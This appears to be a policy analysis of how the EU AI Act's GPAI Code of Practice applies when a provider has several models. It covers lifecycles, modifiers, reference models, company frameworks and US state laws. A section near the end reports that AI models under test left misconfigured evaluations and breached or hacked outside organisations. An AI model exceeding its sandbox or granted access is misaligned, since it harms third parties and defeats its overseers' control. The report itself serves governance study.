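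The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. Anything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, does to the model after that run is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release and however much further training it involves.

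The Commission had planned a stricter rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the April 2025 draft treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if the modification used more than a third of the compute at which a model was presumed to be general-purpose. That was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a three-thousandth of the systemic-risk threshold. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran gives the same figure but describes it as a third of the original model's compute, which would be right only for a model trained with 10^22 FLOP. Under either description, a leading developer could have created several new models a year just by fine-tuning, which would have made one Framework per model close to unworkable. In the final text, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes, the compute threshold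 applies only to other companies that modify the model.

A second large pre-training run produces a new model. This was explicit in the draft, according to Mason Hayes & Curran, and the final text implies it by tying the start of the lifecycle to such a run. A company's models can therefore be roughly counted by its large pre-training runs rather than its product names.

This has several consequences for the Framework:

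- A new release built on an old pre-training run is not a new placing on the market, because the Act defines that as the first time a model becomes available in the EU. The deadline for confirming the Framework two weeks before a model's placing on the market would not return with each release. The signatory would still have to update the Model Report before releasing a material change.
- A model can enter the systemic-risk class without becoming a new model. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^25. The company must then notify the Commission, and its Framework has to take one more model into account.
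- The August 2027 deadline for older models covers them "throughout their entire lifecycle", according to the Commission. A company that keeps improving a model from early 2025 could apparently use the later date for the improved versions too, which seems generous.

The European Commission also uses the lifecycle to explain which work a provider can share between models. In its interpretation, a provider must continuously assess and mitigate systemic risk for each model and apply its governance mitigations throughout each model's life, but it may be able to develop some mitigations once and apply them to all its relevant models. The Code's glossary counts the Framework among the governance mitigations, so this is good support for one Framework per provider, although the Commission doesn't mention the Framework by name. The Commission says more directly that a provider may write one copyright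 policy for all its models.

Counting pre-training runs works less well for some common techniques. The European Commission lists distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) and the merging of weights as reasons why it is hard to say where one model ends. It therefore interprets "model" broadly. A quantised copy is clearly the same model, but it is less clear that a distilled one is, because it may have its own architecture and its own long training run.

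Whether a distilled model is a separate model or a version of its parent can greatly affect the provider's obligations. When a provider adds up the compute behind a distilled model, it doesn't have to include the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the student 2 × 10^24. If the student is a separate model, it falls well below the threshold for systemic risk and probably needs no Framework or Model Report. If it is a version of the parent, the provider has to include it in the parent's risk assessment wherever it adds to the risk. The annex to the guidelines refers to parents "whether or not" they are the same model as the student, so the Commission evidently expects both cases to arise. A student with its own large pre-training run looks like a new model, while one made by briefly adjusting existing weights looks like a version. Cases in between are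 open to dispute, and a provider would have an incentive to argue that its student is a separate model.

If a developer merges two models by averaging their weights, the merged model comes from two pre-training runs, and the provider must count the compute of both. The guidelines contain no rule for deciding whether the merged model continues the lifecycle of one parent model, both or neither.

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, but there is no good evidence that it has changed these rules. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July, but these look like mistakes. The compute threshold it describes was already in the 2025 text, and the Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 as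 the publication date.

### When another company modifies a model

The European Commission considers a company that modifies another provider's model to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

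If an original model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If Company M downloads the weights and trains the model further with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the original compute, it does not become a provider, even though it has used enough compute that a model trained from scratch with it would be presumed to have systemic risk. With 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, M would become the provider of a new model, which would automatically count as having systemic risk. If the original developer had done the same training, there would still be only one model.

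If M can't reasonably be expected to know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. M's modification used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times that limit, so M is a provider. The same modification can therefore give opposite results depending on what the original developer has disclosed. This at least gives modifiers a reason to make a serious estimate.

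The threshold also misses modifications that take little compute but considerably change the systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals, for example, can do this and usually takes a tiny fraction of the model's training compute. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still apply the underlying test and treat such a modifier as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, because it ties provider status "specifically" to modifications above a third. Most modifiers will probably rely on that wording, which leaves the original provider partly responsible for their changes. The Commission justifies the threshold on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change the risk, which suggests that the provider should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones.

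It can be unclear who has modified a model, for example when a customer supplies the data and instructions but the fine-tuning runs on the developer's servers. The European Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the developer keeps the weights, the fine-tuned model is likely to count as another version of the developer's model.

When a modifier becomes a provider, its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. The guidelines contain no such limit for the systemic-risk duties, although the limit is worded in the European Commission's FAQ as if it applied to every duty. It is hard to see how a limit on the systemic-risk duties would work, because a modifier can't judge whether a model could help with a biological attack by testing only the part it added. If the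 modifier signs the Code, it needs a Framework suited to the whole modified model, though it could reuse much of the original developer's.

### Lighter duties for a model like an earlier one

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a signatory do less for a model that adds no material risk over one it has already dealt with. The signatory compares single versions of the models, separately for each systemic risk. A new model may therefore qualify for biological risks but not for cyber offence.

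The signatory starts by choosing a safe reference model. Under Samwald and colleagues' text, a model can play this role if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The signatory has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
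3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

For the date in the first condition, "model" means a single version, because a comparison concerns a single version. Under the lifecycle rule, a version from 2026 can be the same model as one that reached the market in early 2025, but only the 2025 version benefits from the early date. Otherwise, a company could use its newest version as a reference simply because an earlier version reached the market in time.

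The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own to count as similarly safe or safer:

1. After identifying the risks, the signatory doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
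3. No known difference between the models, for example in architecture, tools or safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think that it has increased.

The signatory must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it doesn't know about the reference model. This will be harder for a company that has adapted someone else's model.

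If the model qualifies, the signatory doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations for the risk in question before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model for that risk afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. It can skip the six-monthly updates to that report only if the model qualifies for every risk identified. The signatory must still have a Framework, identify and analyse the risks, and write a Model Report justifying its use of the exemption.

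Appendix 2 doesn't expressly prevent a chain of comparisons. Model B might qualify by reference to model A and, once the AI Office has B's report, become the reference for model C. Each step could include a small gain in capability that seems immaterial by itself, but after five steps the latest model might be noticeably more capable than the only one outside evaluators had tested. A careful signatory would also compare each new model with the original reference.

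A reference model can lose its status, for instance if an incident gives grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another suitable reference or to meet all the Code's duties for the dependent model, including the parts of the assessment the signatory had skipped.

If A turned out to be dangerous, other duties would apply sooner than six months. The glossary defines "similar models" to include both reference models and the models compared with them. A serious incident involving a similar model is one of the Code's examples of grounds for updating a Model Report, and it can also be grounds for an early assessment of the Framework. These duties extend across companies, because the reference model may belong to another company.

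### Groups, acquisitions and borrowed models

Counting providers is easier as long as each developer is a single company. Under the Act's definition, any natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body can be the provider of a model it releases under its own name. In the European Commission's examples, the provider is not always the company that trained the model. If company B develops a model for company A and A releases it, A is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is still the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself.

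The guidelines have no rule for corporate groups. The European Commission's signatory list doesn't help either, because it gives only short names such as Google and Amazon. Under the wording of the definition, a parent and its subsidiary can be two providers because they are two legal persons. If a research subsidiary trains a model and the parent releases it under the parent's name, the parent is the provider, as in the example of companies A and B. If two subsidiaries each release a model under their own names, there are probably two providers.

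The Code offers a little support for counting each legal entity as a separate provider. It says that an independent external evaluator must not depend on "the Signatory or any of its subsidiaries or associates". The reference to subsidiaries and associates would hardly be needed if "Signatory" already meant the whole group. The Code also assigns risk responsibilities to a management body, which it defines as a corporate organ appointed under national law. Each company in a group may have its own.

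Two providers in a group could still adopt the same Framework, as long as each approved it and it described the responsibilities in both. This would often be better than two documents, and it could change the risk tier forecast. If one subsidiary has a model at tier 3 and the other has only reached tier 1, separate forecasts would start from different tiers, even though the two may share researchers and training methods. A common forecast would give the AI Office a better picture of the group.

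The treatment of acquisitions is equally unsettled. If a buyer purchases a developer's shares and leaves the company intact, the provider and its Framework stay the same. If the buyer absorbs the developer, it most likely takes the developer's place as the original provider, and any further training continues the same model. The buyer may then have two Frameworks with different tiers, which it will have to reconcile before it can determine which of its models has reached the highest tier.

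It is harder to say who the provider is when a buyer acquires only the model's weights. On a literal reading of the rules, the buyer is a different actor from the original provider, so it would become a provider only after making a large modification. If the seller has closed down, that could leave nobody responsible for a model still in use. The Commission would probably try to avoid that result, but a buyer would be wise to settle the question with the AI Office before the sale.

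A company can become the provider of a model it has neither trained nor modified. A developer may first supply a model outside the EU and clearly exclude its use on the EU market. If another company then builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission considers that company the model's provider. If three companies did this with the same model, there could be three providers and one model, and one Framework per provider would then produce more documents than one per model. If the model were classified as posing systemic risk, each company would also take on the duties of Article 55, possibly without the information needed to carry them out.

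### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

In 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. On that description, they count as one model under the glossary, whose examples of versions of the same model include those with different safety or security mitigations. They also count as one model under the Commission's lifecycle rule, as long as both come from one pre-training run.

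Anthropic therefore needs only one Model Report for the pair and doesn't have to meet the Code's condition for joint reports, which applies to reports covering several models. The report has to compare the versions' safeguards, risks and evaluation results. Anthropic also can't justify accepting the model's risks by citing only the better-protected version. Its assessment has to cover both versions and any internal version with fewer safeguards than either.

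For comparisons, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 count separately. If the missing safeguards matter for the risk, the less protected version couldn't qualify as similarly safe by reference to the other, even with identical benchmark scores, because Appendix 2 tells signatories to look for such differences in safeguards. The more protected version seems more likely to qualify by reference to the less protected one, but it wouldn't qualify automatically, because the Code lists distribution and the number of users among the sources of systemic risk. If only a few vetted customers could use the less protected version while millions used the other, some harms might be more likely to come from the more protected one, because many more people would be trying to get around its safeguards.

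Anthropic would need a single Framework for this pair whether the rule is one per provider or one per model. It would need two only if the rule were one per version. We can't tell from the announcement whether the pair is also the same model as earlier Claude releases, because that depends on whether Anthropic did a new large pre-training run. The number 5.1 suggests an improvement on an existing model, but developers choose version numbers for many reasons, so the AI Office would have to ask about the training.

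## How developers' published frameworks cover several models

Developers had to decide how their frameworks would cover several models well before the Code existed. Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier AI in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. GovAI adds that these frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including the AI Act. The Code's structure therefore partly reflects the companies' own practices, so similarities between the two are unsurprising and only weak evidence of what the Code requires.

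### Practice before the final Code

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, by Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), is the most systematic early comparison. They took the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft and looked for matching passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

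This bar is lower than it may sound, because five companies out of more than a dozen can be less than 40%, and a company can write something relevant to a measure without doing everything the measure requires. The researchers warned against treating the study as an indication of legal compliance. The study came out on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code, which has ten commitments instead of 16.

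The study drew on companies' safety frameworks and their model cards, which are reports published about particular models. Leading companies therefore already had something like the Code's division between a Framework and Model Reports before anyone required it.

A few months later, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared eight companies and listed one framework each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A companion comparison, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), described oversight by company-wide bodies. At OpenAI, for example, a committee of the board could reverse a decision, and at Google DeepMind several internal councils could review and approve plans for responding to a risk.

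The one-framework-each list shouldn't be taken as a count, however. Within seven months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published a second framework.

### Why two companies have two frameworks

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to the Responsible Scaling Policy it had maintained since 2023. Anthropic said the new document would serve as its compliance framework for California's law on frontier AI "and other regulatory requirements". The older policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice, even where this differs from the law.

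OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. It kept its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks and added a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) described the new framework as applying the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations.

One reason for having two documents is that the law and the companies set different thresholds for serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes in systemic risk a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would exceed the second threshold but fall well short of the first. Anthropic similarly uses "catastrophic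 risk" in its ordinary sense in its voluntary policy and leaves statutory definitions to other documents.

The table shows the documents of four signatories. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute and are accurate as of November 2025.

| Company | Document | Version or date | Scope and treatment of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Models with systemic risk under EU law and frontier models under Californian law; common risk tiers, safeguards fitted to each model and its release, Model Reports |
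| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | The most serious risks from advanced AI; scope doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Anthropic's frontier models; capability tiers for the main categories of risk |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Thresholds based on capability or use; regular reports on all public models and some internal ones |
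| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Company councils review and approve response plans |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | The only framework listed for xAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frameworks, a voluntary one for the company's own purposes and one for legal compliance. Neither company divides its models between them, and a leading model from either company falls under both. This doesn't count as having two Frameworks in the Code's sense, because the voluntary document serves a different purpose.

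OpenAI explicitly addresses the EU, calling its Frontier Governance Framework the public summary of "OpenAI's Safety & Security Framework". The singular strongly suggests that OpenAI has one Framework as a provider, although it does not discuss whether there should be one per provider or one per model.

Anthropic's compliance framework probably also serves as its EU Framework, or as the basis for it. The December 2025 announcement of the compliance framework listed cyber offence, weapons threats, sabotage and loss of control as the risks it covered. By July 2026, Anthropic was also listing harmful manipulation, so the list included all four of the Code's compulsory risks. But Anthropic's public description doesn't link the framework to the Code, and a footnote in the Responsible Scaling Policy refers to separate "compliance frameworks" in the plural, so Anthropic may have another document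 for the EU.

OpenAI and Anthropic are only two of the 22 signatories. Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral AI may have chosen differently, especially if their models differ more from one another than OpenAI's or Anthropic's do.

### OpenAI's account of its EU duties

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its formal powers, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an overview of how its work fits the EU's rules. It lists practices such as testing models before release, publishing system cards (OpenAI's name for model cards) with major releases and bringing in outside experts, but it doesn't go through the Code's measures. For that, OpenAI refers readers to its two frameworks, and the Frontier Governance Framework contains most of the detail.

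The common part of that framework is a set of risk tiers. There are three each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. The cyber tiers work roughly like this:

1. At tier 1, the model gives no more help than public resources do, or gives material technical help with known methods of attack.
2. At tier 2, it removes the bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
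3. At tier 3, a model with tools can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when someone gives it only a goal.

OpenAI places every covered model on the same scale, so a small model might be at tier 1 while the flagship is at tier 2. Before releasing a model, it runs a set of evaluations with cutoff scores, set in advance, that indicate whether the model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule this out. A high score isn't enough to confirm it, so OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as testing by human experts. When it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a new tier, OpenAI has sometimes treated the model as if it had.

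Safeguards are less uniform because OpenAI tailors them to what the model can do and how it plans to release it, so two models at the same tier could have different protections. The company's Model Report gives its reasons for accepting a model's risks and the conditions under which those reasons might stop holding. The framework has no separate rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they would presumably come under the general rule on distribution.

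Some parts of the published text look thin beside the Code:

- There are no tiers for harmful manipulation, although this is one of the four risks for which the Code requires them. OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may often work better than testing a model beforehand.
- The trigger points for lighter evaluations are loose. OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.
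- There is no estimate of when the company expects a model to go beyond the highest tier its models have reached.
- The risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the concern is a model getting around oversight. The Code's Framework has to take into account models under development as well.

Since this is a summary, the full text that the AI Office receives may fill these gaps. The gaps also have little to do with the number of Frameworks. Writing a separate Framework for each model wouldn't produce a good test for harmful manipulation, and a company could just as easily leave internal use out of all of them.

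The same framework also gives a practical answer to two problems that the Code's wording leaves open, one of which is how to treat a corporate group. OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU, while OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with Californian law. Both companies use the same document. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and material changes also go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board in the United States.

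The Framework must be assessed yearly, and the Code appears to count the year from when a model is placed on the market. OpenAI instead counts from the dates the Californian law and the Code took effect, and undertakes to complete an assessment at least every 12 months. A new model doesn't start a new 12-month period, which should satisfy the Code as long as the first assessment isn't late for the first model.

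### Anthropic's policy and its Risk Reports

Anthropic has gone further in separating company-wide rules from information about models. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy applied "AI Safety Levels" both to models and to the safeguards they needed. In October 2024, the company restricted the term to safeguards. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this made it possible to match safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories". A model that was dangerous in biology but weak at AI research no longer had to be put in a single class for all its capabilities.

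Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap with the company's goals and a Risk Report on the models it has in use, both published regularly.

The policy contains four thresholds at which stronger precautions become appropriate. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic calls them thresholds of "capability or usage", and the one for misaligned systems depends on both. A system meets it only if it has some capacity for independent action and deception, and people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The same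 model could therefore be below this threshold when used as a public chatbot and above it when used as an agent working on the company's own code.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has publicly deployed as of a set date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internally deployed models whose risks from misalignment or automated research go significantly beyond those in an earlier report. At a minimum, these include any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

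For each model in scope, the report gives the evaluation results and the safeguards in place. It then assesses each type of threat and the overall risk. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together to avoid repetition, with a justification for each grouping.

Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 March and releases a slightly improved model on 10 April. It publishes a system card with the model, and the next Risk Report, due between June and September, covers the model along with the others. If the April model is significantly more capable than any model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company has to publish a separate analysis at release. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly more risk than the earlier ones, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis.

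The move towards joint reports is fairly recent. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. According to its version history, it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework replaced these reports with ones covering all deployed models, although the off-cycle analyses keep part of the per-model approach.

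One reason to assess models together is that if several of them help to write and review the company's code, their combined opportunities for sabotage may matter more than those of any one model. A Risk Report could supply much of the analysis for several Model Reports, but it couldn't replace them. It can group models because they are similar, which doesn't meet the Code's condition for a joint Model Report, and it may come out months after a model's release.

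Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is not by itself a Framework in the Code's sense. Its thresholds leave out cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which Anthropic covers in its separate compliance framework. Anyone who compares only the better-known policy with the Code will find gaps that the compliance framework may fill.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that future models would need at each safety level. Anthropic now considers such lists too inflexible for future capabilities and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. For example, a developer whose AI could fully automate research should be able to make a strong argument that the AI would not make any user, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

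A policy that demands a strong argument, rather than a list of controls, can more easily fit models that differ a great deal. A coding agent and a biology model can each meet that demand with different safeguards. But such a policy is harder for outsiders to check, because judging whether an argument is strong enough is harder than comparing a model with a list. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on the reports about particular models. Anthropic has committed to outside review of a Risk Report that covers models past the automated-research threshold and contains significant redactions, and it hopes to make such review normal practice.

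Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes were minor, but others altered the thresholds for biological weapons and automated research. Each revision applied to every model in scope.

### METR's example Framework

OpenAI has published only a summary of its EU Framework, so the draft that METR wrote for a hypothetical developer is a useful guide to what a full one might contain. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) first appeared in this form in August 2025. METR based it mainly on the Code's final text and secondarily on common elements of companies' existing policies. In the November edition, it added material for the Californian law and a key that sorts the text by origin:

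- passages from the numbered contents of Measure 1.1 or from the AI Act
- passages from the same measure's general call for a description of risk processes
- passages from the Californian law
- everything else, such as example methods and best practices

A developer using the draft can therefore distinguish what the law or the Code calls for from what METR chose to add.

METR wrote the draft as one document for all of the developer's models, without arguing for this choice. Because METR borrowed from company policies as well as the Code, the draft's structure isn't independent support for one Framework per provider. The draft does show that a single Framework covering all of a provider's models can be worked out in some detail.

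The November edition is much more specific than OpenAI's summary about when to run evaluations. The hypothetical developer runs lighter evaluations at every doubling of effective compute (a measure that also counts improvements in training methods), after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools or giving new teams access to it.

The risk tiers are also general. In the August edition, a model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The biological tier has a less direct test. METR noted that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each taken precautions because their models might have reached a comparable level. It presumed that any model with similar scores on the relevant benchmarks had reached the tier, unless better evidence showed otherwise.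 This company-wide rule therefore depends on comparisons with particular models, including other companies' models.

One safeguard METR suggests requires more than one model. The developer can send requests about cyberattacks from users who haven't gone through an identity check to a model that hasn't reached the dangerous tier. Without comparable tiers for the two models, the developer would find it hard to show that the second was a safe substitute.

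METR left several decisions to be made separately for each model. The developer chooses which risks to add to the four compulsory ones based on the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use, and in the August edition it explains this choice in its model cards. Evaluations determine which tier a model has reached, and the safeguards depend on that tier and on what the developer wants to do next. A model at the biological tier needs strong security before the developer develops it further, and identity checks and filters before outsiders can use it. METR would also rule out releasing such a model with open weights.

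By contrast, the company needs to fill most of the bracketed gaps in the draft only once. These include the reasons for its trigger points and a tier for harmful manipulation, which neither METR nor OpenAI defined. According to another note, a company whose models have already reached the draft's biological tier needs a second, higher tier.

In November, METR wrote that it did not believe the draft Framework was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, and the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a company can't meet that standard just by showing that most of its competitors do the same thing.

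The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that neither the Act nor the Code explains what makes a practice state of the art, who should help determine this or how to settle competing claims. It proposes treating the state of the art as the result of a process that the wider expert community carries forward. On that view, the companies' shared preference for one framework covering many models shows that the arrangement is workable and familiar, but not that it controls the risks. A developer with unusually varied models would need a better reason for using a single framework than that other companies do so.

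### Three models in misconfigured tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed breaches of outside organisations that involved three different models, all in misconfigured evaluations. The models' behaviour mattered, since a model has to act on the access it gets. But the same kind of failure occurred with all three, which suggests a problem in how the company set up and supervised its tests, a process the models shared.

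Alternatively, the three models may have shared a tendency to keep pursuing a task after leaving the test environment, since models from one developer often have similar training. That too would be a problem across models, and separate Frameworks might have missed it just as easily. Three Frameworks that relied on the same testing team and configuration would have repeated the same weakness.

In the July 2026 update of its transparency pages, Anthropic listed its safeguards for testing: two-person controls, checks on each user's access, multifactor authentication, and restrictions on where evaluations run and on data storage. These measures mostly protect the models and the data from people, and do much less to protect outside organisations from a model under test.

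OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, lists running models in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with outgoing connections restricted by default. OpenAI's models still hacked into a platform for programmers during security testing that summer. Whether the measure was missing from that test, badly configured or too weak, listing it in a company-wide framework didn't guarantee that it would work.

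After a failure like Anthropic's, a company would have to review its Framework and its reasons for accepting the risks of each of the three models and of any other model it had tested the same way.

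## How other laws divide company-wide and product-level duties

A fault in a shared process, such as Anthropic's misconfigured tests, can affect everything a company makes, while other faults affect only one product. Laws on medicines, oil rigs and other kinds of AI address both. Most use one document for the company and further documents for its products, but they differ on whether a company may divide the company-wide document.

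### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

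The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same definitions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The California Legislature had tried a different approach in 2024 with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but the governor vetoed it.

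| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| General document | "a frontier AI framework that applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models" | Same words | "a written and separate safety and security protocol", in place before training of a covered model begins |
| Documents for a model | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Same | Test records before release, then a yearly compliance statement |
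| Review of the general document | At least once a year | At least once a year | Once a year |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

SB 53 is clearer than the Code about what the general document covers. A signatory of the Code writes its Framework "taking into account" its models, while a framework under SB 53 "applies to" them. If a developer with four frontier models wrote two frameworks, each covering two models, neither would apply to "the developer's frontier models" in the ordinary sense. The developer could argue that the two documents form one framework, because the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" and a company can keep its protocols in several files. Together, the files would then have to cover all four models.

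California's framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and risks from internal use. It must also describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The company-wide document therefore contains the rule for when the next product-level document is due, whereas in the EU the Code itself sets more of that rule.

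The transparency report contains basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer also summarizes the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. A developer can include all of this information in a system card. The report is similar to the Model Report in the December 2024 draft of the Code, which documented one application of the Framework.

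Smaller frontier developers have to publish the basic report when they release a model, but they don't need a company-wide framework, because that duty depends on the company's size. According to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments turned the bill's earlier "safety and security protocols" into frontier AI frameworks and limited them to large developers. The Code has simpler rules for small companies, but any signatory with a systemic-risk model needs a Framework.

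Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries are due on a schedule rather than at each release and can cover several models at once, much like Anthropic's Risk Reports. They also cover internal use before release, which the Code's Model Reports may not cover.

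New York's lawmakers largely copied this arrangement. JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, notes that the governor and legislative leaders used California's law as the framework for the RAISE Act. Still, there are some differences:

- A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects. In California, it describes how the developer "approaches" them.
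- A large developer needs a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and its contacts. It must renew the statement every two years, and also whenever ownership of the frontier model changes. A sale of model weights, which the EU guidelines leave unclear, would at least prompt a new filing in New York.
- If a developer doesn't comply with its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

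For the EU, a provider could write a separate Framework for each model, but it would still need a framework covering all its frontier models in both states, and it would have to keep that document consistent with the others. One company-wide Framework can serve the EU and both states if it also covers models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which the state laws leave out. METR designed its example Framework to meet both the Code and SB 53.

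However, the two state laws shouldn't count as independent evidence for a single framework, because New York followed California and the legislature's findings in both laws describe frontier AI frameworks as an established industry practice. The lawmakers made the companies' own arrangement compulsory. This is good evidence that regulators can work with that arrangement, but the lawmakers don't appear to have compared it with one framework per model.

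### SB 1047 and its separate protocol

SB 1047 comes closest to requiring a general document for each model. The developer would have had to implement a "written and separate" safety and security protocol "before beginning to initially train a covered model". The bill doesn't explain "separate", which could mean separate from the protocols for other models or from the company's other documents, such as its ordinary security policy.

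Several provisions support the first reading. The duty arises whenever a developer starts to train a covered model. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as "the covered model" is available, plus five years. The yearly review must account for changes in that model's capabilities.

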